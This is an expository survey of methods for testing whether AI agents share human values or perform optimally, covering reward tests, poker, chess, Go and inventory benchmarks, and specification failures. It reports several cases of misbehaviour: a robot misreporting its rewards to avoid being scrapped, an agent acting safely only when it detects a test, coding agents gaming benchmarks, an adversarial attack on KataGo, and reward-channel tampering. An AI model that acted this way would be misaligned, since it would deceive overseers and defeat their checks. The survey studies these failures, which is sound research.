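The robot with rewards (3, 1) fails because it would recharge. The 3 it earns by working on a full battery more than makes up for the step it loses. The robot with rewards (−5, 1) passes even though its reward for working on a full battery is −5, because it receives that reward only once and then earns 1 at every step on a low battery. With rewards (19, 9), always working is optimal, but recharging when low is equally good for the robot, so the human can't rely on it to keep working.

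Brown and colleagues call the set of rewards satisfying all these inequalities the aligned reward polytope. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, and here it is a wedge in the plane with a and b as its axes. For larger problems, they assume that the human's and the robot's rewards are both weighted sums of the same k features, such as the colour of a square or the speed of a car. Each inequality compares a right action with a wrong one in some state. Many follow from the others, and the tester can find and remove these with linear programming. She solves the MDP only once, under her own rewards, and never has to work out the robot's policy.

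Their proof that passing guarantees alignment has a gap when the human is indifferent between two actions. Suppose a robot can either deliver a parcel or enter a side room with two switches. Delivering the parcel is worth 1 to the human, and pressing either switch is worth nothing to her. The robot also values the parcel at 1, but it values pressing the left switch at 3 and the right switch at −3. In the inequalities, the side room's value is what the robot would get there if it followed the human's policy. If that policy picks a switch at random, the average is zero, so the robot passes. But it would actually enter the room and press the left switch. This can't happen when the human has a single best action in every state, as she does with the battery robot.

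### Four kinds of question

The number of questions depends on what the robot can report. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to.

| What the robot reports | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| All its reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in a chosen state | at most k |
| Its values for states and actions | at most k(d + 1) |
| Which of two sequences of events it prefers | grows with the logarithm of the precision required |

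The battery robot has two features, working when its battery is high and working when it is low. The tester could ask for both weights at once, or for each reward separately. She could also calculate the rewards from the values the robot reports. If working on a high battery is worth 11 and having a low battery is worth 10, the reward for working when high must be 11 − 0.9 × 10, or 2.

A tester who can ask about preferences could ask whether the robot would rather keep working on a low battery forever, or recharge once and then keep working. For a robot with rewards (2, 1), these options are worth 10 and 9.9. For one with rewards (3, 1), they are worth 10 and 10.8, so it would rather recharge, and that answer fails the test. The answer to a similar question about resting once on a full battery gives the other inequality, and the two answers together determine whether the robot passes.

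In larger problems, the tester can use randomly chosen pairs of sequences. Each answer rules out some of the remaining reward functions, and the volume of those left shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. But such a test can fail a good robot. Suppose the tester asks the robot with rewards (−5, 1) whether it would rather rest forever or alternate between working and recharging. It prefers to rest, while the human prefers the alternation, but the disagreement doesn't matter because this robot would never do either.

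### When the robot only shows its actions

Brown and colleagues prove that if a tester can ask only what a robot would do in a given state, no finite number of questions can establish exact alignment. Suppose a robot should keep working when its battery is low, but recharges at random 1% of the time. It has a 37% chance of giving the right answer 100 times in a row, and about a 0.004% chance of doing so 1,000 times. The chance never reaches zero, however many times the tester asks. If she knew that the policy never randomised, she could verify it in a finite MDP by asking once in every state.

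The owner may not need exact alignment, however. The robot that recharges 1% of the time falls short of the optimum by only about 0.01. After 300 correct answers in a row, the tester could rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. But she would have to repeat the test in every state that matters.

The researchers therefore tried three rules of thumb for choosing the states. One picks "critical" states, where the best action is much better than the average action. Another picks the states that produced the essential inequalities. The third picks states along the routes most useful for teaching somebody the human's rewards.

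In random grids with misaligned robots, asking for reward weights or preferences produced no mistakes, and the teaching routes were nearly perfect. A test built from the states behind the inequalities was shorter but passed more misaligned robots. The critical-state test needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the rewards were no more complicated.

### An island and a motorway

One of the test worlds was an island on which a robot had to reach a goal without entering the water. The reward was +50 for the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for each water square. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational robot with these features. One tested whether it would rather finish than cross more ordinary squares, and the other whether it would rather cross ordinary squares than water.

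A second experiment used simulated driving, where positions and speeds vary continuously, so nobody can list the inequalities state by state. The human also didn't have to write down her rewards. A program showed her pairs of short drives and turned her preferences into a test. It dropped questions where the estimated difference in value was below epsilon, because an acceptable robot might answer those differently.

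The best tests classified every robot correctly when the human was simulated, and one needed only six of the original 100 questions. The researchers labelled a robot "aligned" if it agreed with the simulated human on more than a thousand questions. The six questions therefore predicted the result of a much longer questionnaire, which is a weaker result than predicting how well a robot would drive.

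In a small pilot study, the researchers supplied real preferences themselves, and the highest accuracy was 72%. They had tried to include equal numbers of aligned and misaligned robots, so guessing would have been right about half the time. They labelled each robot by judging whether its best drive seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it doesn't examine situations that a reasonable driver rarely reaches. Some of the errors may therefore have come from wrong labels rather than from the test.

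### Two questions for every world

A robot that passes a test for one MDP may fail in another. Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions, each about an artificial world, are enough to test a robot for all MDPs that have the same states and the same human rewards, whatever their actions and transition probabilities.

In every state of these worlds, the robot can stay or gamble. The gamble leads to the human's favourite state with some probability, and otherwise to her least favourite. Suppose her rewards run from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, and she gives another state 0.6. A robot that shares her values should stay in that state if the gamble's chance of success is 0.575, and gamble if it is 0.625. If it makes both choices, its reward for that state, on the same scale, must lie between those two numbers. In one artificial world, the chance of success is slightly below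 the human's reward for each state, and in the other it is slightly above.

The permitted difference in rewards is epsilon × (1 − γ) / 2. At a discount factor of 0.9, a difference of 0.025 guarantees an epsilon of 0.5, on a scale where the highest possible value is 10. At 0.99, the same epsilon requires a difference of at most 0.0025, so the tester must choose in advance the highest discount factor she wants to cover. A failed test proves less than a passed one, because robots with quite different rewards can have the same optimal policy.

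The phrase "two questions" also understates what the test asks, because each question requires the robot's entire policy. In a world with a million states, the answer has about a million parts. The tester must be able to build worlds with any transition probabilities she chooses. The robot must be rational, know how each world works, and keep the same rewards in all of them. The proof also misses the case of a robot that is indifferent between all states. Such a robot counts as rational and could pass by happening to stay in one world and gamble in the other, but passing would not show what it will do next.

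### Is the agent rational, and does it answer truthfully?

Rationality and truthfulness can conflict for a robot that understands why it is being tested. Suppose the robot with rewards (3, 1) knows that its owner will scrap it if it fails. If it passes and starts work with a full battery, it can collect about 15.8 in reward by recharging whenever the battery runs low. It collects nothing if it fails, so the rational choice is to report (2, 1). The proofs don't cover this robot, because they assume that a robot's answers reflect the rewards that guide its behaviour.

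*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested related assumptions on 20 language models. Each model chose between pairs of tasks and then did the task it had chosen, so that each answer had a consequence. A rational agent that prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. More capable models had fewer such cycles and stronger preferences. But several models were strongly influenced by the order of the options, which should not matter to an agent choosing by the value of the task. The researchers corrected for this statistically, and a tester could ask each question in both orders.

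The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of the effect implies that, other things being equal, they would choose such a question about one time in seven. A test of values may need to include such questions, although avoiding them is not evidence that models lie.

Another finding bears on the assumption that the human and the robot share the same features. The models strongly preferred questions similar to what they wrote when free to write anything, and the researchers saw no obvious reason for this in the models' training. A tester who didn't expect this preference might never ask about it. Suppose the battery robot truthfully reports rewards of (2, 1) for working but also gets a reward of 3 for each step of rest, which nobody asked about. Resting forever is worth 30, so the robot never works on a full battery. The preference question about resting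 once would have exposed this reward, because it compares whole sequences of events and doesn't depend on the tester's list of features.

Asking an agent for its reward weights is the easiest kind of test, but it works only if the agent knows its own priorities. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other attributes. They used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. These weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new problems. The attribute the models named as most important matched the estimated weights only 61% of the time.

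Some of this disagreement may come from errors in the estimated weights, which failed to predict a fifth of the choices. Even so, the disagreement suggests that a tester should have a language model make choices instead of asking it to describe its priorities. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) also compares the principles that models state with their choices in concrete scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that those choices were hypothetical, so the models didn't face the consequences.

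An agent may also behave well only when it can tell that somebody is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives the example of a robot crossing a grid that contains lava. Every test layout has guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use do. If the robot takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't, no number of tests with guardrails can distinguish it from a robot that is always careful. The paper's general theorem follows almost directly from the assumption that such agents are possible, and it gives no estimate of how common they are. Santos-Grueiro also proves that the less an agent's observations reveal about whether it is in a test, the less its behaviour can differ between testing and use.

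### Predicting choices in a new setting

An agent's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its values. A battery robot with the same rewards as the human would still recharge if it wrongly believed that each recharge allowed two steps of work at the higher reward. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can predict without knowing the agent's beliefs in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent maximises a known outcome and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where people have observed it.

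The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the data, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. All of those patients recover with A, and half recover with B. Doctors then plan to give every patient a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy.

This changes nothing for the 40%. But the data don't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure was healthy, so the system could believe that all of them would recover, or none. Its expected recovery rate could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% with A, and from 20% to 80% with B. Two systems that had behaved identically so far could make opposite choices.

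If 90% of patients had healthy blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, the ranges would be 90% to 100% for A and 45% to 55% for B. An observer could then be certain that the system wouldn't choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in this way. Observing the agent in more settings narrows the ranges. If the agent learns only that something has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

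They also relax the assumption that the observer knows the agent's goal. Suppose the system pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes. In the original example, the system might have considered A worse than B by up to 40 percentage points. With the proxy, their bound allows a gap of up to 64 points. If nothing connects the proxy with recovery, past behaviour doesn't constrain the system's choice.

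The two-question theorem avoids this uncertainty by assuming that the robot knows how every world works. A verifier who can't make that assumption needs evidence about the agent's beliefs as well as its values.

### Inferring what a language model was trained to want

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to recover a language model's rewards from its output. For each prompt, they compare text from a model trained to be less toxic with text from the original model. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the model's internal representation of the text. Because many sets of weights could explain the same output, they keep a probability distribution over the weights and update it with five batches of data.

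The distribution narrowed with each batch. The researchers also used the inferred rewards to train the original model. Training with the reward inferred after one batch produced evasive and broken-off text, but the rewards from later batches reduced toxicity about as well as the true training signal. In a separate test on helpfulness, the inferred reward scored the trained model's text higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

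A narrow distribution doesn't prove that the weights are right, because it can also narrow when no weighted sum of these features describes the model's behaviour. The method covers only rewards that are weighted sums of these features. The method also estimates the reward without checking whether a model with that reward would always act acceptably. The aligned reward polytope is meant for that check.

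*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats human wishes as a population of separate requirements instead of assuming a single true reward. It studies whether a system that meets a sample of these requirements will also meet others from the same population. Its guarantees cover only that population, and somebody still has to judge whether the population represents what people want.

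## Comparing trained agents with a calculated optimum

When the optimum for a task can be calculated, a tester can measure how far an agent's performance falls short of it. Unlike a test of the agent's values, this doesn't require the agent to be rational or to answer questions truthfully. The number of attempts limits the precision of the measurement, and the result doesn't prove anything about tasks outside the test. Researchers have done this longest with games, which have complete rules and an agreed way to win.

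### Poker and the worst possible opponent

How well a strategy does in a game depends on the opponent. Suppose a player always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. The player scores 0 on average against somebody who chooses at random, but loses every time to somebody who always chooses paper.

Exploitability measures how badly a strategy can fail in this way. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game is the average result a player can guarantee with the best strategy. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average result falls below that value against the opponent best able to beat it. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1, the value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. Always choosing rock has an exploitability of 1 because it loses every round to paper, while choosing uniformly at random is optimal and has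 an exploitability of 0. Always choosing rock still averages 0 against this optimal player, so a match between them would not reveal the weakness, however long it lasted.

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 3 × 10^14 different situations in which a player may have to act. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (2017), Bowling, Burch and colleagues describe Cepheus, a near-optimal strategy they first published in 2015. They had a program play against itself. For every situation, it kept a running total of how much more each action would have earned than its actual play, and it chose actions in proportion to these totals. No total could fall below zero, so an action that had looked bad came back into use as soon as it proved useful. The computation took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

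Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, the big blind being the larger of two compulsory opening bets. To show how small this is, Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who plays the most effective strategy against Cepheus without a mistake, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Luck moves the result of a single hand by about 5 big blinds, so even after about 61 million hands this player would have at least a one-in-twenty chance of being behind. "Essentially solved" therefore means epsilon-optimal, with an epsilon too small for a person to detect reliably in a lifetime of play.

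The researchers calculated exploitability by working out the strongest possible opponent's play against Cepheus through the whole game, rather than estimating it from matches. The same calculation shows that the dealer can always earn an average of at least 87.7 thousandths of a big blind per game by playing as Cepheus does, and can never average more than 89.7 against it. The value of being the dealer therefore lies between these two numbers.

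Cepheus also gave researchers a near-optimal opponent for older programs. The losses below are in thousandths of a big blind per game.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to the worst possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in a match in 2008, but an opponent using the best counter-strategy would have won 235 from it, nearly five times the 50 that a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus but was almost twice as exploitable. Its worst-case loss was more than half the 750 that a player would lose by folding every hand. Its designers had built its strategy from fragments they solved separately, a method that doesn't guarantee any limit on exploitability.

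These weaknesses would have been very hard to detect in a match, because even after 100,000 ordinary games the margin of error is about 31, which is more than any program in the table lost to Cepheus.

Low exploitability doesn't guarantee high winnings. A player who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors wins nothing, on average, from somebody who always chooses rock. Cepheus won 87 per game from the best fifth of its regular online opponents and 225 from the worst fifth, but a strategy designed to exploit a particular player's mistakes could have won more.

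### Chess endgames and Go

Published tables give perfect play for chess endgames with up to seven pieces, though nobody has calculated it for the whole game. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used such tables to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result under perfect play, such as turning a win into a draw, so a move that only delayed a win did not count.

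The test covered about 20.6 million four-piece positions. Without search, a barely trained network made a mistake in 10% of them, and a strong network in 0.23%. When the strong network also searched 400 continuations per move, it made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. With three pieces on the board, it made no mistakes using the same search.

In endings with a queen against a rook, the network was least accurate at distances from checkmate that few positions share, so it had probably seen few examples in training. Searching a little more didn't always help. In one position, the program needed to search about 12,000 continuations to find a winning move. In another, the network chose correctly without any search, but searches of up to 1,600 continuations led the program to a worse move.

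*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compares the networks of two leading chess programs on endings with three to five pieces. Without search, each network made mistakes in 1% to 2% of positions overall. Stockfish's network made none with a king and rook against a lone king, but went wrong in 9.6% of the drawn positions with a queen against a rook. Its results on three-piece endings were therefore a poor guide to its play in some four-piece endings.

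Some mistakes by Stockfish's network would also surprise a human player. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, it gave up the win in only 0.26% of won positions, but in 87% of those the pawn was under attack. These results understate how well the full programs play, because Sadmine and colleagues limited the strength of both and tested the networks alone. Adding a small search removed most of the mistakes in the four endings where they tried it.

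In Go, the most serious weakness appeared in positions that strong players seldom create. KataGo plays far better than any human. In 2022 and 2023, a team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a second program solely to beat it, and this program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could beat the second program. It led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounded and captured it. A strong amateur learned this strategy and beat top programs without a computer's help.

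Go is too large a game for anyone to calculate KataGo's exploitability, but a successful attack puts a lower limit on it. A failed attack would not have established an upper limit, since somebody else might find a better attack.

### Managing stock for 26 weeks

Language-model agents mostly do work that has no complete rules, so researchers who want to compare them with an optimum have to invent a task. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) puts an agent in charge of ordering stock for an electronics importer. Shipping a unit by sea costs $4 and takes three weeks, flying it in costs $15 and takes one week, and every unit of unmet demand costs $20. The agent has to use noisy weekly figures to infer six hidden conditions that affect its costs, such as whether the port is congested or a supplier is failing. It must also write down its reasons for each order.

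Deb and Krishnan compare each run with two policies that face exactly the same events. The lower one is a fixed rule that tops up the stock to a set level every week and ignores all warning signs. The upper one is a reference policy that sees the same figures as the agent. It uses Bayes' rule to keep an exact probability for every possible hidden state, a method known as a Bayes filter. Each week it samples about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions against all of them, and takes the cheapest. The agent's score is

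skill = (cost of fixed rule − cost of agent) / (cost of fixed rule − cost of reference)

In July 2026, four models each managed the stock once on each of 50 seeds (a seed is a number that fixes all the random events). On the first seed, for example, managing the stock cost $9,101 with the fixed rule, $6,932 with the reference, and $8,539 with Claude Sonnet 5. Compared with the fixed rule, Claude Sonnet 5 saved $562 and the reference saved $2,169, so the model's score was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26.

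| Model | Average skill | Seeds cheaper than the fixed rule | Hidden problems named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 88% |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 84% |

Agents beat the reference in 33 of the 196 scored runs, partly through luck. In its first week, a canal closure looks identical to a false alarm, so an agent that ignores every alarm will save money on some seeds and lose it on others. The reference is also not optimal, even on average. It considers only three order sizes and assumes that a simple rule will place all later orders. It also never buys reports that reveal the true state of the canal or a supplier, although the agents can. On one seed the fixed rule was cheaper than the reference, and Deb and Krishnan left that seed out of the scores. A skill of 1 is therefore a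 demanding standard, but agents can exceed it, and the distance from 1 does not measure exactly how far an agent is from the optimum.

All four models identified most of the hidden problems, usually within a week, and the two with the lowest scores were slightly faster. The models differed more in how they responded. When a canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro diagnosed the problem correctly, then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units when it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way. It scored −1.45, far below the fixed rule. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the seeds where freight prices spiked, it never fixed its freight rate, even though it described the spikes in its reasons.

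Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail at control, not at working out the state of the world. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a model can name a problem correctly and still be wrong about its effects. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had no stock left and correctly wrote that the port was congested, but ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit, even though those units were stuck behind the same congestion. The model may have failed to act on a correct belief, or it may have been wrong about when the units would arrive. The reference policy also uses the true probability of every event, while the models had only a description in words, so some of their shortfall may come from not knowing how long a typical problem lasts.

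They report that, in long disruptions, 34% to 43% of the weeks in which a model had named a real problem still ended with empty shelves. This measure also needs careful interpretation. For every model, shelves were empty more often in those weeks than in troubled weeks without a diagnosis, probably because severe problems are easier to notice.

### Giving a solver the model's own estimates

A cleaner experiment changes only how the moves are chosen. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, simulated a coding task in which each move took some minutes of work and the true probabilities were known. When a language model chose every move, a task took between 32.2 and 33.0 minutes on average. When a language model only estimated the probabilities and a standard algorithm for solving MDPs computed a policy from them, a task took 29.9 minutes, the same as with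 a policy computed from the true probabilities. The estimates were therefore good enough for optimal decisions, and tasks took 8% to 10% longer without the solver.

Vatsa and Eiers also tested Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than those in STOCKTAKE, on 60 randomly chosen stock-ordering problems from InventoryBench. It scored 0.560, although it received a standard formula's recommendation before each order. A solved policy that used no language model scored 0.598. Nobody has shown that this policy is optimal, so the model's shortfall from the optimum may be larger.

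Falling short of the optimum doesn't always matter much. In a third task, an agent had to help simulated customers repair their phones. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 332 of 342 cases by itself, even though it didn't check for faults in order of how common they were. The order didn't matter as long as the agent eventually made every check.

Requiring the exact optimum is much stricter. In *AlgoWorlds* (2026), agents use tools to gather information about a problem and then submit a single decision, which is right only if no other decision is better. No agent was right more than 40% of the time. Every model gathered enough information to determine the best decision in more problems than it got right. Many of the wrong decisions were workable but not optimal.

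Language models can perform very differently when they write a policy in advance instead of making each decision as it comes. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), Kimi-K3.1-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote neural networks to act as policies for three tasks, and a model checker calculated each network's exact probability of success. In all 18 runs, the network produced at the first step had the highest possible probability, before the models had seen any optimal actions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did worse than a fixed rule at managing stock, wrote half of these networks. The tasks were very different, so this doesn't prove that writing a policy caused the improvement, but it does mean that a model's shortfall on one kind of task is a poor guide to its performance on another.

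Two of DeepSeek's networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states but still had the best possible chance of success from the starting state, because their bad choices in the other states did not affect that chance. They were not optimal from every state.

### Poor evidence or poor conclusions

An agent that has to find something out can fail by collecting uninformative evidence or by drawing the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that measures these failures separately. The game has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the other three show it half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to say which button is the odd one out. In each round, up to three buttons may be unavailable.

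At the start, each button has a 1/4 probability of being the odd one. If the player presses button A and sees red, Bayes' rule raises A's probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 37.5%. If the player sees green, A's probability falls to about 6% and each of the others rises to about 31%. Guiomar and colleagues calculated the optimal strategy exactly: always press the available button most likely to be the odd one, and name the most likely button at the end. This strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games.

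To break down a player's shortfall, they keep the presses the player made but replace the final answer with the best one given the evidence from those presses. This hybrid player's shortfall from the optimum comes from poor sampling, and the rest of the original player's shortfall comes from poor inference.

The 46 people who completed the experiment succeeded in about 61% of games, and the best models did about as well. But they lost their points in different places:

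| | Lost to poor sampling | Lost to poor inference |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, mainly improved the models' conclusions. Across eight models, it reduced the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Without it, GPT-5 chose which button to press almost regardless of what it had seen. With it, the button GPT-5 pressed in the last round of a long game had a 61% probability of being the odd one, but the button it finally named had an 80% probability. People and models had similar overall success rates, so those rates alone would not have revealed this weakness in sampling.

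Part of the difference arises because models sometimes wasted a turn by pressing an unavailable button, which the screen didn't let people do. The greater effect of reasoning on inference remained when the researchers excluded games with such presses. The game is also tiny compared with real work, and OpenAI and other developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.

### Wrong moves on a wrong map

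An agent that makes a bad move may have planned badly, or planned well but misunderstood its environment. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish these causes by looking inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model with public weights, walk one step at a time through grids with walls, which it could see in full as text. They compared each step with A* search, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path.

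The model took an optimal step 97% of the time on the smallest grids, which were 7 by 7, and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. All of its steps were optimal on grids without obstacles, compared with 67% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

A decoy did affect the model's behaviour. When a grid contained a key but no door for it to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal steps led towards the key. Tests on grids without keys would not have revealed this habit. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

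They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to decode the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe identified 70% to 76% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. They then calculated the best steps on this decoded map and found that 58% of the model's wrong steps on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

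This evidence is suggestive at best. On an open grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so a fair number of wrong steps would match the decoded map by chance. Overall, the model's steps also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, about 87% against 83%. If the model used the decoded map, one would expect its steps to fit that map better.

The researchers also tried to make the model act as if the agent or the goal were somewhere else by changing its internal activity. Changing a single layer at the points in the text where the probe had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers changed every layer at once at certain other points. So finding a map inside a model with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it.

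### Does a network calculate the optimal solution?

A verifier who knew that a network worked by the same method as an optimal agent would have some reason to trust it on untested inputs. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks with memory work this way. In each training episode, the network faced a new version of a task, such as a coin with a different unknown bias, so it had to learn how to learn within an episode. The researchers chose 14 tasks with a known Bayes-optimal solution, the policy that does best on average over the distribution from which the tasks are drawn. In ten tasks the network predicted the next observation, and in four it chose between two levers that paid out at random.

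The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents, and training runs that started differently converged on the same behaviour. To compare how the agents worked internally, the researchers tried to translate each agent's internal states into the other's. A perfect translation always maps a state of the first agent to a state of the second that produces the same output.

The researchers could work out the optimal agent's state from a trained network's state, but they couldn't always do the reverse. Suppose every bias of the coin is equally likely at first. After h heads and t tails, the optimal prediction for heads is (h + 1) / (h + t + 2), so an optimal agent only has to remember the two counts. It is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, and in both cases it predicts heads with probability 3/5. A trained network can be in a different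 state after each sequence, even if it makes the same prediction. The researchers think the networks remembered the order because nothing in training rewarded them for forgetting it.

When they checked untrained networks, they found that in several tasks the optimal agent's state was about as easy to recover from an untrained network as from a trained one. A network with random weights still tends to enter a different state for every sequence of inputs, so its state contains the counts along with everything else. In any research of this kind, therefore, finding the right quantities inside a network doesn't prove that training put them there, or that the network uses them. Comparing outputs does distinguish a trained network from a random one.

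*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) addresses the mismatch between optimal behaviour and untidy internal states. The researchers added modules that learn by making predictions, which brought the network's internal states closer to the optimal ones in a two-lever task. A verifier might prefer such a network because its states are easier to interpret, even if it acts no better.

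In a related 2026 study, Guiomar and colleagues examined GPT-OSS-20B as it played their button game. They could use the model's internal activity to predict which button it would choose. In one game, the evidence first favoured button C and later button A. When the model reasoned at length, its internal state moved from the region associated with C to the one associated with A, a few rounds behind the optimal probabilities. When it reasoned little, its internal state stayed near the C region throughout. The researchers describe this as a correlation and didn't test whether changing the internal state would change the choice.

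Mikulik and colleagues attribute the optimal behaviour in their tasks to a network large enough to represent the optimal policy and training that continued until the network learned it. They warn that either condition may fail in more complex tasks. Researchers usually cannot calculate the optimum for those tasks, so they could not detect the failure by comparing the agent with it.

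## When the written objective or the model of the world is wrong

Russell and colleagues warn that a verified agent can still do harm if the assumptions φ about its environment are false or the requirement ψ is not what people want.

Their example of a bad requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner asks it to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its dirt container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. In a room with ten spoonfuls of dirt, a robot that cleans the floor once collects ten, while one that keeps dumping can collect thousands. The dumping robot is therefore optimal, and a correct certificate would confirm that.

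### Why no proof can settle what people want

As Russell and colleagues say, the requirement should concern how clean the floor is, but they know this only because they know what vacuum cleaners are for. They could not have proved it, because "beneficial" has no formal definition to compare ψ with.

Listing more requirements doesn't solve this. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, point out that people can often judge a particular behaviour without being able to state the rule they are applying. People also discover what they want by watching a system work. For example, a manager may not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent pays out a four-figure one.

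The assumptions φ raise a similar problem, because a more detailed description of the world is still a model that may leave something out. Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for small, closed problems. If people only want an 8-bit adder to return the sum of two inputs modulo 256, the requirement is exact and there are only 65,536 pairs of inputs to check. If they also care about the adder's power consumption, they need a separate requirement for it.

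### A store that stored nothing

A key-value store is a program that saves values under names, called keys, and returns them on request. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote and tested such stores, then repeatedly revised them to make them faster. After about 12 rounds without progress, one store suddenly became about six times faster. A surprised reviewer read the code.

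The benchmark calculated each value from its key and a small number called a seed. The agent noticed this, so its store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on each request. Every answer was correct and the store passed its checks without ever storing the values. In the researchers' sample specification, 250 million values of 100 bytes each would take up 25 gigabytes, while the seeds would take up 4 gigabytes, within the 8-gigabyte memory limit.

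Krentsel and colleagues find both of Russell's failures here. The requirements omitted the rule that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, which few people would think to write down. The tests also relied on values being predictable, which real ones are not. Liu and colleagues recommend adding hidden randomness to the values and checking that they survive a restart.

In another run, the agent left out the hash function, which normally turns a key into a location in memory. This worked because the keys in the test data were closely packed whole numbers. Liu and colleagues count it as a hack, since most real keys would collide, but say it would be a legitimate optimisation if the user had specified such keys. The code would be identical in both cases, so no one could tell from the code alone whether the agent had cheated.

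A formal specification would have helped. In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report spending $50 on the same system and getting a fast store that lost updates. They argue that with a formal contract, such a store would fail its proof. The store that kept only seeds would fail too, provided the contract applied to every possible value. But a contract that doesn't cover power cuts still permits a store that loses all its data when the power fails.

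*Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) describes how to find some of these omissions by writing a small concrete test of a verified program and trying to prove that the test always succeeds. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that its output be in order. That specification is too weak to prove that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3, because an empty list is also in order. The failed proof reveals the gap, but somebody has to think of the right test first.

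Agents can also exploit a false φ. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to reduce delays in a protocol for exchanging messages between computers. The benchmark set each message's delay independently, so the agent sent every request twice to the same destination and used whichever copy arrived first. With independent delays, if half of all messages are slow, both copies are slow only a quarter of the time. On a real network, the same congestion could easily delay both.

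### Seizing the reward channel

Suppose the owner of the vacuum cleaner now rewards it for a clean floor. The reward has to come from some measurement, such as a camera image, so the robot can get the same reward by covering the camera with a picture of a clean floor. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence counts only the rewards an agent observes, so Soares and Fallenstein expect that agents with high scores on it would probably find ways to control their observations instead of changing the world as their designers intended.

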